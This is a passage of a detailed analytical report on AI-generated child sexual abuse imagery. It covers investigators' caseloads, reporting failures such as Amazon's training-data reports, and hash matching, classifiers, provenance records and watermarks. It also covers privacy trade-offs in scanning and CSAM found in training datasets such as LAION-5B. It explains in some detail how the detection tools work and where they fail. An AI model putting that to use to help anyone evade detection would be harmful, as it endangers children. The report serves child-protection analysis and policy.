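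The objection does not apply to wholly synthetic images, which show no particular person, and Moen and Sterri limit their case to material that involves no actual child. But users do not keep to that limit, since most viewers of AI imagery in the Finnish survey had also seen altered images. A rule that permitted only images of invented children would need some way to certify where each image came from.

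Ó Ciardha and colleagues leave open a role for some controlled material, on the stricter condition that it neither depicts real children nor is built from representations of them. Material from a model trained on photographs of real children would fail that condition, even if the training data contained no CSAM.

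## The load on investigators

Police have to deal with synthetic imagery whatever its effect on the people who view it. In *Operation Cumberland* (2025), an Australian Federal Police press release, acting superintendent Kurt Wesche said the force was "concerned AI-generated material diverts our investigative resources from finding real children". Global Child Exploitation Policy states as fact that the imagery strains police. Neither source gives figures for hours, officers or delayed cases.

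*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study of the CyberTipline, is the best account of investigators' work. The researchers interviewed 66 people, mostly in the second half of 2023, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff of NCMEC and online platforms. Few reports involved AI at the time, so the study shows how busy investigators already were.

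### From the company to the detective

A typical report begins when a company's software matches a file to a list of known CSAM. The company then fills in NCMEC's form, often automatically. The form has boxes for whether an employee looked at the file, whether it may be a meme and whether it involves generative AI. Companies fear the legal risk of leaving something out, so they send almost everything, including old pictures that people share as jokes or in outrage. An employee of a company new to reporting told the researchers "It's best to over-report", but asked them whether that was right.

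Stanford's 2025 study, based on 52 interviews, found that mainstream platforms report the CSAM they discover without systematically checking whether it is AI-generated, which leaves that job to NCMEC and the police. Some platform staff thought AI material was uncommon on their services, which is weak evidence if their companies were not checking.

NCMEC tries to locate the user and links reports about the same person. In 2025 it escalated more than 53,000 reports to police as urgent. Two court rulings limit what it can do, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that NCMEC is a government body or agent, so the constitutional limits on searches apply to it. In 2021 another held that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the company has already viewed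 it. NCMEC therefore cannot open many of the files it passes on. This matters less when a file matches a known image, because the match shows what it probably is. A newly generated image has no known match, so if nobody at the company looked at it, its content may stay uncertain until a detective gets a warrant.

Many of the American reports go to 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces. A task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, about eight every working day. The detective has to read each one, decide whether there was a crime and work out which force has jurisdiction. Establishing jurisdiction alone may take several subpoenas. Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest range from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

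Grossman and colleagues concluded that deciding which reports to pursue is a bigger problem than the number of reports. Two reports of a single uploaded image can look the same, yet one can lead nowhere while the other uncovers ongoing abuse. One single-image report led to five arrests, including a man who was selling his own son. Officers choose using experience and names they recognise, which one interviewee compared to holding a finger up to feel the wind.

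Synthetic imagery makes this choice harder because it weakens one of the few useful clues, which is whether a picture is new. A familiar picture usually shows a child whom police have already found, while a new one may show abuse that is still going on. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes an imaginary detective who spends 15 minutes closing three reports about a well-known meme and 30 minutes studying one new video for clues. A realistic synthetic image looks new, so it is likely to take the detective as long as the video.

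### Searching for the child

Investigating a case includes getting warrants, searching a home, interviewing people and examining every device found there. One task force officer said this now takes about six months, not counting the time spent identifying victims, and called it "a lot of work for just one tip". Delays also used to lead to lost evidence, because companies had to keep reported material for only 90 days. A 2024 law eased this problem by extending the period to a year.

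Whether there is a real child to identify depends on the kind of image. Altered images show real children, sometimes many. In September 2026 a court in Georgia sentenced a man who had stocked drink machines in schools to 40 years in prison for turning pictures of minors into abuse material, and officials put the number of victims at more than 150 (Croft (2026), in *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors*). The case began with a student's report, according to WSB-TV's *Student report led to man's child sexual exploitation case* (2026). Investigating a case like this is part of protecting real children.

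There is no child to find in a wholly synthetic image, but an officer who is unsure whether an image is synthetic has no obvious point at which to stop looking. Police do not seem to have published a count of such searches. Catherine De Bolle, Europol's executive director, expected the problem to grow and warned in 2025 that a larger volume of material makes it harder to identify offenders or victims (LBC's *25 arrested as part of global crackdown*).

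Police cannot save time by giving every AI report low priority. In early 2024, NCMEC told the Stanford researchers about numerous cases that it had to escalate quickly. In some, the user had made the images from photographs of children they had access to, and in others an offender was using the images for extortion.

### How much of the load comes from AI

Investigators were overloaded before they saw much synthetic imagery. The caseloads above date from 2023, when fewer than one in 7,000 CyberTipline reports were linked to AI. In 2025, the 182,000 reports that NCMEC connects with possessing, making or trying to make synthetic CSAM were about 0.9 per cent of the total. If they reached task forces in the same proportion, a detective with 2,000 reports a year would see about 17 of them. Counting all 400,000 AI-related reports other than Amazon's would raise that to about 38. The true number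 could be higher, since the estimate leaves out synthetic images that everyone mistook for real ones and assumes that AI reports are no more likely than others to concern American users.

Other changes have added far more work. According to NCMEC, reports of online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes, rose by 158 per cent in 2025 to 1.4 million, partly because reporting it became mandatory in 2024. The increase of about 860,000 is more than four times the 182,000.

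Grossman and colleagues warned in 2024 that a "coming wave" of unique AI-generated images would multiply every existing problem. NCMEC had recently received a million reports in one day for the first time, because of one viral meme, and its staff coped only because software could group the copies. The researchers wrote that a million different images would be unmanageable with the technology and procedures NCMEC had then.

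Nothing on that scale had happened by the end of 2025. NCMEC staff had labelled about 158,000 files as AI-generated in three years. Even if all of them had arrived in 2025, they would have been about 1 per cent of the files staff labelled that year. The warning could still prove right, because it was about how little new material NCMEC's systems could absorb, and that limit matters more as production grows.

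### Amazon's reports

Much of the belief that AI-generated CSAM had already surged came from one misunderstood figure. *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (The Star, July 2025) put NCMEC's count of AI-generated CSAM reports at 485,000 for the first half of 2025, against 67,000 for all of 2024. The article, first published in the New York Times, called this an explosion but added that AI material was still a tiny fraction of the total.

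Bloomberg reported the explanation in January 2026, and Riana Pfefferkorn, one of the Stanford researchers, wrote to NCMEC the same day (Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*). Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, and they came from its checks of training data, not from generated images. Amazon matched the data against known CSAM using a deliberately loose threshold, which by its account produced a high percentage of false positives. Many of the files may therefore not have been CSAM. NCMEC said the reports contained neither the file nor its hash. Amazon's AI division sent an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025.

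Amazon made 30,759 reports in 2024. If it marked them all as AI-related, they made up almost half of that year's 67,000 AI-related reports.

Pfefferkorn blames both organisations. Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences. NCMEC's form had one box for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for generated images, for text requests and for known CSAM that users had uploaded to an AI service. NCMEC had known about this ambiguity for at least a year. It replied that it was modernising its systems over several years, but that a better form could not help if companies chose to leave out the details. The reply is partly fair, but a form with separate boxes would have made the misunderstanding much less likely.

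Amazon's reports probably took up little of any detective's time. NCMEC cannot refer a report to a particular force without knowing where the offence took place, so it could only make these available to federal agencies. The extra work fell mainly on NCMEC. In 2025, more than 10 per cent of all company reports, or over two million, lacked the information NCMEC needed to locate the offence, and Amazon's 1.1 million could account for about half of them. This burden was a by-product of AI development, because it came from a company checking its training data and reporting the results badly. The remedy is better reporting, which would be needed even without synthetic images.

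### Operation Cumberland and a Danish prosecution

Danish police led Operation Cumberland, an investigation into wholly synthetic imagery, with Europol's support. In November 2024 they arrested a man who, according to Europol, had made such imagery and distributed it through an online platform, where users made a symbolic payment and received a password. Australian police say their Danish colleagues identified 273 subscribers in 19 countries.

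To trace subscribers, investigators had to obtain records from companies in several countries. The Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others* explains the legal steps using the arrest of one suspect in Banja Luka. Investigators needed orders requiring companies to hand over subscriber, account and payment data, and perhaps further orders to stop them from deleting it. The forces also relied on treaty rules for sharing electronic evidence across borders.

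Most of the arrests took place on 26 February 2025. BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reports that police had by then arrested 25 people, searched 33 homes and seized 173 devices. Examiners have to go through about five devices per search. There were more than 270 suspects, so much of the work remained. Europol called the investigation "exceptionally challenging" because many countries had no law against such material.

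According to Europol, the images on the platform depicted no real victim. The officers could have spent those months on cases with a child to rescue, and this is the operation's best evidence for Wesche's concern. But the searches also had some chance of uncovering other crimes. Australian police allege that they found child abuse material on devices in both homes they searched, but did not say whether it was synthetic. Most viewers of AI imagery in the Finnish survey had also viewed images of real children, so an investigation that starts with AI imagery may well find both.

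A single defendant can also create a lot of work. In a case in the district court in Randers, Denmark, the indictment covered 36,209 fictitious images divided into three categories (Retten i Randers' *AM2025.06.12V* (2025)). Sorting them by eye at ten seconds each would take about 100 hours. The charge concerned possession on 15 November 2023, and the court received the indictment a year later and gave judgment in January 2025.

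### The claim that real images are fake

Synthetic imagery also lets people caught with real recordings claim that the recordings came from an AI model, a claim the IWF lists as the "deepfake defence". Investigators then have to prove that the recordings show a real child.

Defendants made versions of this claim long before today's models existed. On Moderated Content in early 2024, Pfefferkorn said that defendants had argued for years that prosecutors must prove the picture showed a real child, usually with no better reason than that Photoshop exists. This did not persuade juries, and many defendants pleaded guilty anyway, particularly when police already knew the recordings well.

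The claim that an image is AI-generated has become more plausible, because many viewers cannot tell generated images from real ones. It may also help defendants more in part of the United States, where a federal appeals court held in the Anderegg case that the constitution protects the private possession at home of AI-generated images that depict no real person (Gullon-Scott, 2026, *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*). The defence helps much less in Britain or Australia, where possessing a realistic image is a crime whether or not the child exists.

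If police already know a recording, an earlier identification of the child can rebut a defendant's claim that it is AI-generated. The claim is harder to rebut when the recording is new and nobody has identified the child, and those are the cases in which a child is most likely to need help. It is unclear how often defendants make this claim, so the added burden on investigators is only a concern for now.

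Prosecutors can often avoid the dispute by relying on other files. Pfefferkorn expected that investigations beginning with an AI image would often turn up large collections of confirmed real material, which is easier to prosecute. In Alaska, a man who had contacted police to report someone else's sexual interest in children was sentenced to 5.8 years for receiving real CSAM and creating AI-generated images (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska's *Anchorage man sentenced to 5 years for receiving child pornography*).

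### The people who have to look

At some point a person has to look at the images. NCMEC analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. In Mexico, some members of the small federal team that handles CyberTipline reports had been viewing this material daily for a decade when Grossman and colleagues did their interviews. Companies often let software report known images without human review, partly to protect their employees from trauma.

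Hash matching already saves analysts much work because so many files are copies. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent NCMEC in 2025, 48 per cent were unique, as were 28 per cent of the 26.3 million videos. But someone still has to look at each new file. Synthetic imagery adds mainly new files, so it increases the work that hash matching cannot do.

Software that sorts new images, for instance by the likely age of the person shown, could reduce that part too. In 2024 the Stanford researchers found that NCMEC struggled to use such tools because of legal restrictions on putting its data on cloud services. NCMEC also had trouble keeping engineers because technology companies could pay them more.

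Automated reporting can also shift work from company moderators to police. When a company reports a file that none of its moderators has viewed, a detective may have to apply for a warrant and then view it. The researchers want the Supreme Court to decide whether a match to a known image makes the warrant unnecessary. A ruling that it does would save police a lot of time on old recordings, but none on newly generated images that match no known image.

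## How the imagery is detected

Detection software does three jobs, and a tool that is good at one may be useless for the others. It can recognise an image already judged illegal, assess an image that nobody has seen before, or estimate whether the child in an image is real. Recognising known images works very well. Assessing new ones is possible, though companies have only begun to publish their error rates. The tools are weakest at estimating whether the child is real, which is what an officer deciding whether to search for a child most needs to know.

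### Recognising a known image

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's raw data. Identical files have identical hashes, but even a slight difference between two files gives them unrelated ones. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of Facebook's matching software, explains that investigators need more than this because images pick up small changes as people share them, such as a new file format or added text.

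A perceptual hash is a fingerprint based on how a picture looks, so similar pictures get similar fingerprints. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft introduced in 2009, is the most widely used for CSAM. According to *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a study of automated content analysis, PhotoDNA starts by converting the picture to greyscale and shrinking it to a standard size. Facebook's PDQ, which anyone may use, reduces a picture to 256 bits.

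A simplified fingerprint of eight bits shows how the comparison works. Suppose the software divides a picture into eight squares, measures the brightness of each from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and gets 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 70, 50 and 170. The average is 120. Each square brighter than the average becomes a 1 and each darker square a 0, so the fingerprint is 11001001.

Suppose someone saves the picture in another format and adds a caption. The squares now measure 204, 178, 66, 41, 188, 135, 52 and 168, with an average of 129. The caption has raised the sixth square above the average, so the new fingerprint is 11001101. It differs from the original in one place, a distance of 1. An unrelated picture with the fingerprint 01100011 differs from the original in four places.

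The operator then sets a distance threshold. If it is 1, the captioned copy counts as a match and the unrelated picture does not. Nine of the 256 possible eight-bit fingerprints are within that distance of the original, so a random fingerprint would match about 3.5 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 2 increases the number of matching fingerprints to 37 and the rate to 14 per cent. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. Real systems can tolerate some differences because 256 bits allow about 10<sup>77</sup> fingerprints, but real pictures are not random, so someone has to measure how often unrelated ones match.

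*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gives the best-known measurement of PhotoDNA's accuracy. Large private tests suggested that it wrongly matches about one picture in 50 billion and catches more than 99 per cent of true copies, provided nobody has tried to defeat it. Outsiders cannot check these tests, but even if the false-match rate were a thousand times higher, a billion innocent pictures would produce only about 20 false matches.

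The matching threshold matters as much as the software. To illustrate the trade-off, *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) set PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash loosely enough to match 1 per cent of harmless images, which would mean ten million false matches for every billion scanned. Amazon's reports on its training data also resulted from a deliberately loose threshold.

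Child protection bodies keep the main lists of fingerprints. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*, NCMEC offers companies separate lists for known CSAM, other exploitative material and CSAM made with generative AI. The IWF's list has more than three million entries, including the AI images that its analysts judge realistic. The IWF also runs a matching service for small companies with little technical expertise. Some companies add fingerprints of material their own staff find.

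A newly generated image is on none of these lists, because its fingerprint can only be added after someone has found and assessed the image. Running the same model again with the same request normally produces a different picture with a different fingerprint. On Moderated Content in early 2024, David Thiel said people were already producing thousands of new images a day. Matching still helps once a synthetic image starts to circulate, because every participating platform can block copies after an analyst has listed it.

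### Recognising a new image

Companies use classifiers to find images that are not on any list. A developer trains a classifier on a large set of images that people have labelled as illegal or lawful. The model scores each image, and a training program compares the score with the label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can score images that were not in the training set. The company using it chooses a score above which the software flags an image.

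A classifier's performance is measured by its *recall*, the share of illegal images that it flags, and its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct. A higher cut-off usually improves precision and lowers recall. Levy and Robinson illustrate this with a system that finds abusive accounts, such as spammers, from their connections to other accounts. At 95 per cent precision, it found only half of the abusive accounts. Levy and Robinson doubt that any such system would do as well on child sexual abuse.

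Detection models are difficult to train because almost nobody may legally possess the images a developer would want to use. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches. Some developers train on CSAM that NCMEC or the IWF has verified, usually by working with a body that may lawfully hold it. Others use no CSAM and combine a model that detects nudity with one that estimates age.

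The combined method tends to miss abuse where the child's face is out of view or there is no explicit nudity. A model trained on verified material can recognise both, according to François and colleagues. The combined method also inherits the errors of age estimation, so it may flag a young-looking adult. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) proposes using file and folder names as evidence, which a classifier can read without anyone opening the picture.

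For years, buyers of these tools could not compare them. Vendors did not publish how often their products missed AI-generated material, or whether they worked equally well for children of different ages and skin colours. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, with those from Thorn and Google dominating the market. They report that organisations give up on such tools because they cannot evaluate them.

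OpenAI broke with that practice on 16 November 2026, when it released a free classifier for vetted organisations with a model card describing how it built and tested the model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that on images uploaded by its users the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer pictures than its existing tool and still find about the same number of abusive ones. If so, each flag is nearly twice as likely to be right, since about the same number of abusive images would be found with 52 flags instead of 100. These estimates don't establish either tool's precision, because a doubling could be from 5 to 10 per cent or from 40 to 80 per cent.

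Companies that tried the classifier early reported more concrete results. At fal, a service that hosts generative models, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes video tools, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The fal and invideo AI figures do not measure how much the classifier missed.

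Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier caught 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for Black children was two and a half to four times as high. If the test images resemble those in circulation, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. The tags use American racial categories, which only roughly match what a camera records, and the cause of the gap is still unknown.

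Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect other classifiers to have similar ones. François, who co-wrote both articles, has an interest in the new classifier as president of ROOST, a non-profit that built it into its free moderation software. Their point about comparison still holds, because no other developer of CSAM classifiers publishes a model card. François and colleagues suggest that NCMEC or the IWF could hold a secure set of verified images and run developers' models on it, so that all the models would be tested on the same images and no company would need to hold them.

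Training on old recordings might also leave a classifier weak on synthetic imagery. François and colleagues list a classifier's miss rate on AI-generated CSAM among the figures that buyers need but cannot get. A classifier that recognises abuse from a picture's content may still work on synthetic images, because it does not need to know how the picture was made. But generated images may contain poses, faces or textures that are rare in the training set, and only tests on confirmed synthetic material can show how much that matters.

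### One bad image in 100,000

Even an excellent classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the images it searches for are rare. If 10,000 of a billion images are illegal, a classifier that flags 99 per cent of the illegal images and 0.1 per cent of the others will flag 9,900 illegal images and about a million legal ones. Only about 1 per cent of its flags will be correct.

| Images searched | Illegal images | Innocent images wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
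|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,900 | about 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 0.01% | 9,900 | about 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 0.001% | 9,900 | about 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,900 | about 990 | 91% |

The last row uses the same classifier as the first, but its precision is far higher because one image in 100 is illegal instead of one in 100,000. A classifier can therefore be very useful on a suspect's hard drive but nearly useless, on its own, across a social network. For the same reason, a precision figure such as fal's 72 per cent cannot be assumed to hold for a service with different users.

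Human review is the usual remedy for false positives. ROOST explains in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that an organisation can use the free classifier only if it can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Google's tool assigns each image a priority for review, so staff see the most likely cases first. In the example, checking a million flags at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, or 70 weeks for one person. A large company can afford that, but the harder problem is that employees would look at nearly a million innocent pictures, many of them private and some showing the users' own children.

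Companies can shorten the queue by requiring a second piece of evidence. If a check on the account, such as its past conduct, supports 95 per cent of the correct flags but only 1 per cent of the false ones, about 9,400 correct flags and 10,000 false ones remain, so nearly half are right. The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Two image classifiers trained on similar pictures may well be wrong about the same holiday photograph, so a known CSAM file in the same account corroborates a flag much better than a second classifier does.

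OpenAI combines several detection methods, according to *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). It matches uploads against fingerprints of known material, runs Thorn's classifier to look for new material, and uses other classifiers that consider the context of a conversation. Staff review a case only after a classifier has flagged it. OpenAI has since joined Lantern, a programme through which technology companies exchange signals about child exploitation, so that evidence on one platform can support a suspicion on another.

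### Deciding whether the child is real

Officers cannot use a classifier that identifies abuse to determine whether there is a child to rescue. Fortune (2026) reports that the authorities treat incoming generated images and photographs the same way, which is a sensible default while it is uncertain whether a real child is involved.

Investigators have to determine both whether software made or altered an image and whether it shows a real child. Altered images and new AI-generated pictures of known victims show real children, so an officer could not set aside a picture just because a perfect detector flagged it as AI-generated.

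*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT, discusses when a generated face counts as a real person's. It considers this mainly for intimate images of adults, where the law requires the person depicted to be real. No guidance specifies how similar the two faces must be. One study it cites compared faces generated by six systems with the real faces in their training data. By a computed similarity score, some generated faces matched real ones in every dataset. When people checked the matches, some contained no visible face, and reviewers disagreed about others.

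Investigators can also identify people by skin marks, tattoos or the pattern of veins in a hand. Mai and colleagues are unsure whether anyone has tested if such marks remain reliable in synthetic images. Software can narrow the search, but a child's identity is certain only when someone finds the child, the original photograph or an earlier identification.

Three families of methods address the other question, whether software made the image. One looks for *statistical traces*. A camera sensor leaves faint noise in a photograph, and a generator leaves its own patterns, often invisible to the eye. The detector is a classifier trained on both kinds of image to tell photographs from generated images.

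Such detectors learn the traces of the generators that supplied their training images, so they can fail on new generators, which appear every few months. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) trained a detector in the usual way on images from generative adversarial networks, an older design, and found that it failed on images from newer kinds of model. Their own method used a model trained for a more general purpose and was about 26 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier detector on kinds of generator it had not seen. Detectors can be made to generalise better, but their accuracy on older generators is still a poor guide to how well they will work on new ones.

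The errors have different consequences. Suppose police receive 1,000 new images, of which 900 are wholly synthetic and 100 show real children, and a detector is right about 95 per cent of each. It labels 140 images as real, 95 correctly and 45 wrongly, which leaves police far fewer to investigate. But it also labels five photographs of real children as synthetic. If a new generator appears and the detector recognises only 60 per cent of the synthetic images, police would have 455 images to investigate, and the same five photographs would still be mislabelled. Officers would reach those five later if they used the label only to decide which images to examine first, but they would not look for the children at all if they treated the label as final.

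Police have begun to try such tools. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that the Cyber Crimes Center of the US Department of Homeland Security had given the company Hive a $150,000 contract for software that identifies AI-generated images, to help investigators concentrate on real victims. Part of the case for choosing Hive was a University of Chicago study in which its detector did better than four others at recognising AI-generated art. Art is very different from grainy amateur photographs, and Hive had not trained the detector specifically on abuse imagery. The new OpenAI classifier also has a signal for CSAM that may be AI-generated, a feature that, according to Newsroom America, no other widely available tool offers.

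All of these tools are still compared with human judgement, which is becoming a less reliable benchmark. Thiel noted in 2024 that child protection specialists do well partly because they are looking for signs of generation. Ordinary viewers are not, and some were asking online for the names of adult models who did not exist. Even the IWF's analysts can no longer rely on a polished look to identify generated imagery.

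*Provenance records* describe how a picture was made, so nobody has to infer it from the pixels. Under the main standard, from an industry group called C2PA, the camera or editing program computes a cryptographic hash of the picture, records how the picture was made, signs both with a secret key and attaches them to the file. Anyone can later check the signature with the matching public key and compare the hash with the picture. If both checks pass, the record belongs to that picture and nobody has changed the picture since it was signed. A signed record from a camera is therefore good evidence that the picture is a photograph, and one from an image generator is good evidence that it is AI-generated. Most pictures have no record, and a missing record doesn't indicate whether a picture is real or generated.

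A *watermark* is a signal in the picture itself, usually too faint to see, that the developer's software adds during or after generation. A detector looks for the pattern and calculates how likely it is to occur by chance. An unmarked picture would match all of a pattern of 32 random bits about once in 4.3 billion tries. False alarms can therefore be very rare, which makes a positive result far more useful than a score from a trace detector. But a watermark exists only if the developer added one, so not finding one proves little. EU rules on marking AI content may make watermarks and records more common.

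Mai and colleagues describe how police can use watermarks in criminal cases. The watermark on an image from a seized computer shows which model produced it and, with other evidence, can help police work out whether the owner made the image or downloaded it. But a program that edits a photograph of a real child may also mark the result as AI-generated, so neither a watermark nor a record can show that there is no victim.

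### Privacy, encryption and wrongful accusation

Critics of scanning everyone's pictures object that it treats millions of innocent people as suspects. Defenders can answer this well for hash matching, because the software only determines whether a picture is close to one on the list, and false matches are so rare that hardly anybody's private photographs reach a reviewer. Their answer is much weaker for classifiers, which have to judge every picture and, as the billion-image example shows, may send many innocent ones to strangers. Companies can reduce these errors with a high cut-off and a second signal, though they will then miss more abuse. François and colleagues argue that secrecy has hurt the defenders of scanning, and they blame the lack of published information about errors for halting some child safety programmes in the EU.

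When a service encrypts messages from end to end, only the sender and recipient can read them, so the company cannot scan them on its servers. To get round this for photographs, Apple announced in 2021 that iPhones would compare pictures with a list of known CSAM before uploading them to its storage service. It dropped the plan in December 2022 after strong criticism from security researchers.

The critics worried mainly that whoever controls the list controls what the phones look for. A fingerprint reveals nothing about the picture behind it, so neither users nor outside experts can check a list by reading it. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* argues that someone could repurpose such a system to watch particular people. Apple replied that it would use only fingerprints supplied by child protection bodies in at least two countries, so that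 no single government could add its own. Levy and Robinson also thought that scanning on the device could be made safe in many situations. The two-country rule protects against one government, but less well against several acting together or a later law that orders the company to change the rule.

In the debate over encryption, checking pictures only against a list of known images is the easiest form of device scanning to defend, but it would miss newly generated images. To find those, a phone would have to run a classifier on private pictures, where false alarms are most common and review by a stranger is most intrusive.

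Mistaken flags can do lasting damage to the people flagged. The New York Times reported in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and Google closed his account and reported him. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google stood by its decision and did not restore the account, so he lost years of email and photographs. The picture was new and did show a naked child, so the classifier had not misread its content, but it lacked the medical context.

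Defenders of scanning point out that a flag only starts an inquiry and that the police reached the right conclusion in this case, but the father still did not get his account back. A better safeguard is to require several independent indications before anyone acts. Apple's plan would have required about 30 matches before a person reviewed an account. If one innocent picture in a million matched by mistake, a library of 20,000 photographs would have about a 2 per cent chance of containing a false match and practically no chance of containing 30. Such a rule would have protected the father, but it would also have missed an abuser who uploaded one new picture of a child.

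## Keeping abuse imagery out of training data

Detection software deals with images that already exist, but developers can also act earlier by controlling which images a model is trained on. Companies have tools for removing abuse images from training data. It is much harder to prevent a model from producing such images when its training data contained none, and experiments so far have not been encouraging.

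### Why web collections contain it

A large image model needs an enormous number of captioned pictures, and developers get most of them with software that gathers links and captions from public web pages, some of which contain CSAM. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the known abuse images in one collection came from mainstream social media and popular adult sites, among other sources. Nobody can look through a collection of five billion pictures, which would take about 158 years at one picture a second without breaks.

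American law also discourages people from checking datasets for CSAM, because viewing it can be a crime even for that purpose. Before 2023, people who worked with these datasets often suspected they contained CSAM, but nobody had measured how much. Bryce Westlake, an academic who studies CSAM, told 404 Media (*Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, 2023) that dataset builders probably ignore the problem because they have no solution to it.

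### The LAION-5B case

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, assembled LAION-5B in 2022 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The dataset is a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions and other labels, so anyone training a model on it has to download the images separately. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator, used parts of the dataset. LAION had tried to filter out illegal material with keywords and an image classifier, but one of its engineers wrote in 2021 that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

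David Thiel began checking the dataset in September 2023, after an outside researcher raised concerns. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that he could do this without looking at the images. He started with entries that the dataset's labels suggested were most likely to be illegal and sent their links to a PhotoDNA service, which fetched the images and compared them with known CSAM. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may lawfully view such material, then checked the matches. Thiel widened the search to entries that resembled the confirmed ones, ran Thorn's classifier to find images that weren't on any list, and compared fingerprints in the dataset with a list from NCMEC.

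*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes many hundreds of known abuse images in a popular AI training dataset, as well as new ones that outside bodies later verified. Thiel examined more than 32 million entries and found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). He considered the count far too low, because the lists of known CSAM are incomplete and about 30 per cent of the links he checked no longer worked. He guessed that the true number might be two to five times as high. The rate among the 32 million entries cannot be applied to the whole dataset, because he had chosen the most suspicious ones.

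LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the study came out. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg reporter only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks. The complaint is reasonable, since security researchers normally warn an organisation before publishing. But when someone flagged a suspicious entry to LAION in August 2022, an engineer took seven months to respond, according to 404 Media.

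In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) had compared the dataset with 14 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre, 2.2 million from the IWF and Thiel's own list, and removed 2,236 links. The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches and the IWF's only 18, so a developer who relies on a single list may miss most of what another would catch. Thiel had warned that a corrected dataset could become a guide to the images taken out of it. LAION also removed tens of millions of other links, which hides the illegal ones. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million entries, and a stricter version that also drops most adult sexual content leaves out about 176 million.

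LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound, since many of those links were probably dead, and says it refutes claims that there were many thousands. The figure may well be an upper bound on working links to images that the hotlines had already catalogued, but it does not cap the total CSAM in the dataset, because LAION matched exact fingerprints, which miss altered copies, and no list includes images that nobody has reported. More of the links would also have worked when developers downloaded the pictures for training. Even five times Thiel's count of suspected items would be about 16,000 images, or fewer than three in every million.

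Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Thiel wanted websites to stop distributing the early models that had no safeguards, but nine days after his study came out, he knew of no site that had removed one. Stability AI, the company behind most versions of Stable Diffusion, said in response that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset of the dataset and that another company had released the version in question.

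A much smaller dataset had a higher share of such images. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported on a research collection of more than 700,000 images, which developers use to build software that detects nudity. The centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be CSAM or other harmful material involving minors, about one in 1,000. More than 120 showed victims whom the authorities had identified or already knew of. The centre did not look for unknown material, so its count is also a minimum.

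More than 250 academic works had cited the collection, used it or relied on a classifier trained on it. The collection had been available for download since 2019, and the images stayed on the download site until the centre sent a removal notice. Researchers trying to make the internet safer had therefore been downloading images of abused children for years, probably without knowing it.

### What Amazon found

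Amazon checks public web data for known CSAM before training its models. In 2025 its software flagged 1,098,047 items. The company removed and reported all of them, and they made up most of the AI-related reports that NCMEC received that year. The number stunned child safety experts, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the reports "inactionable".

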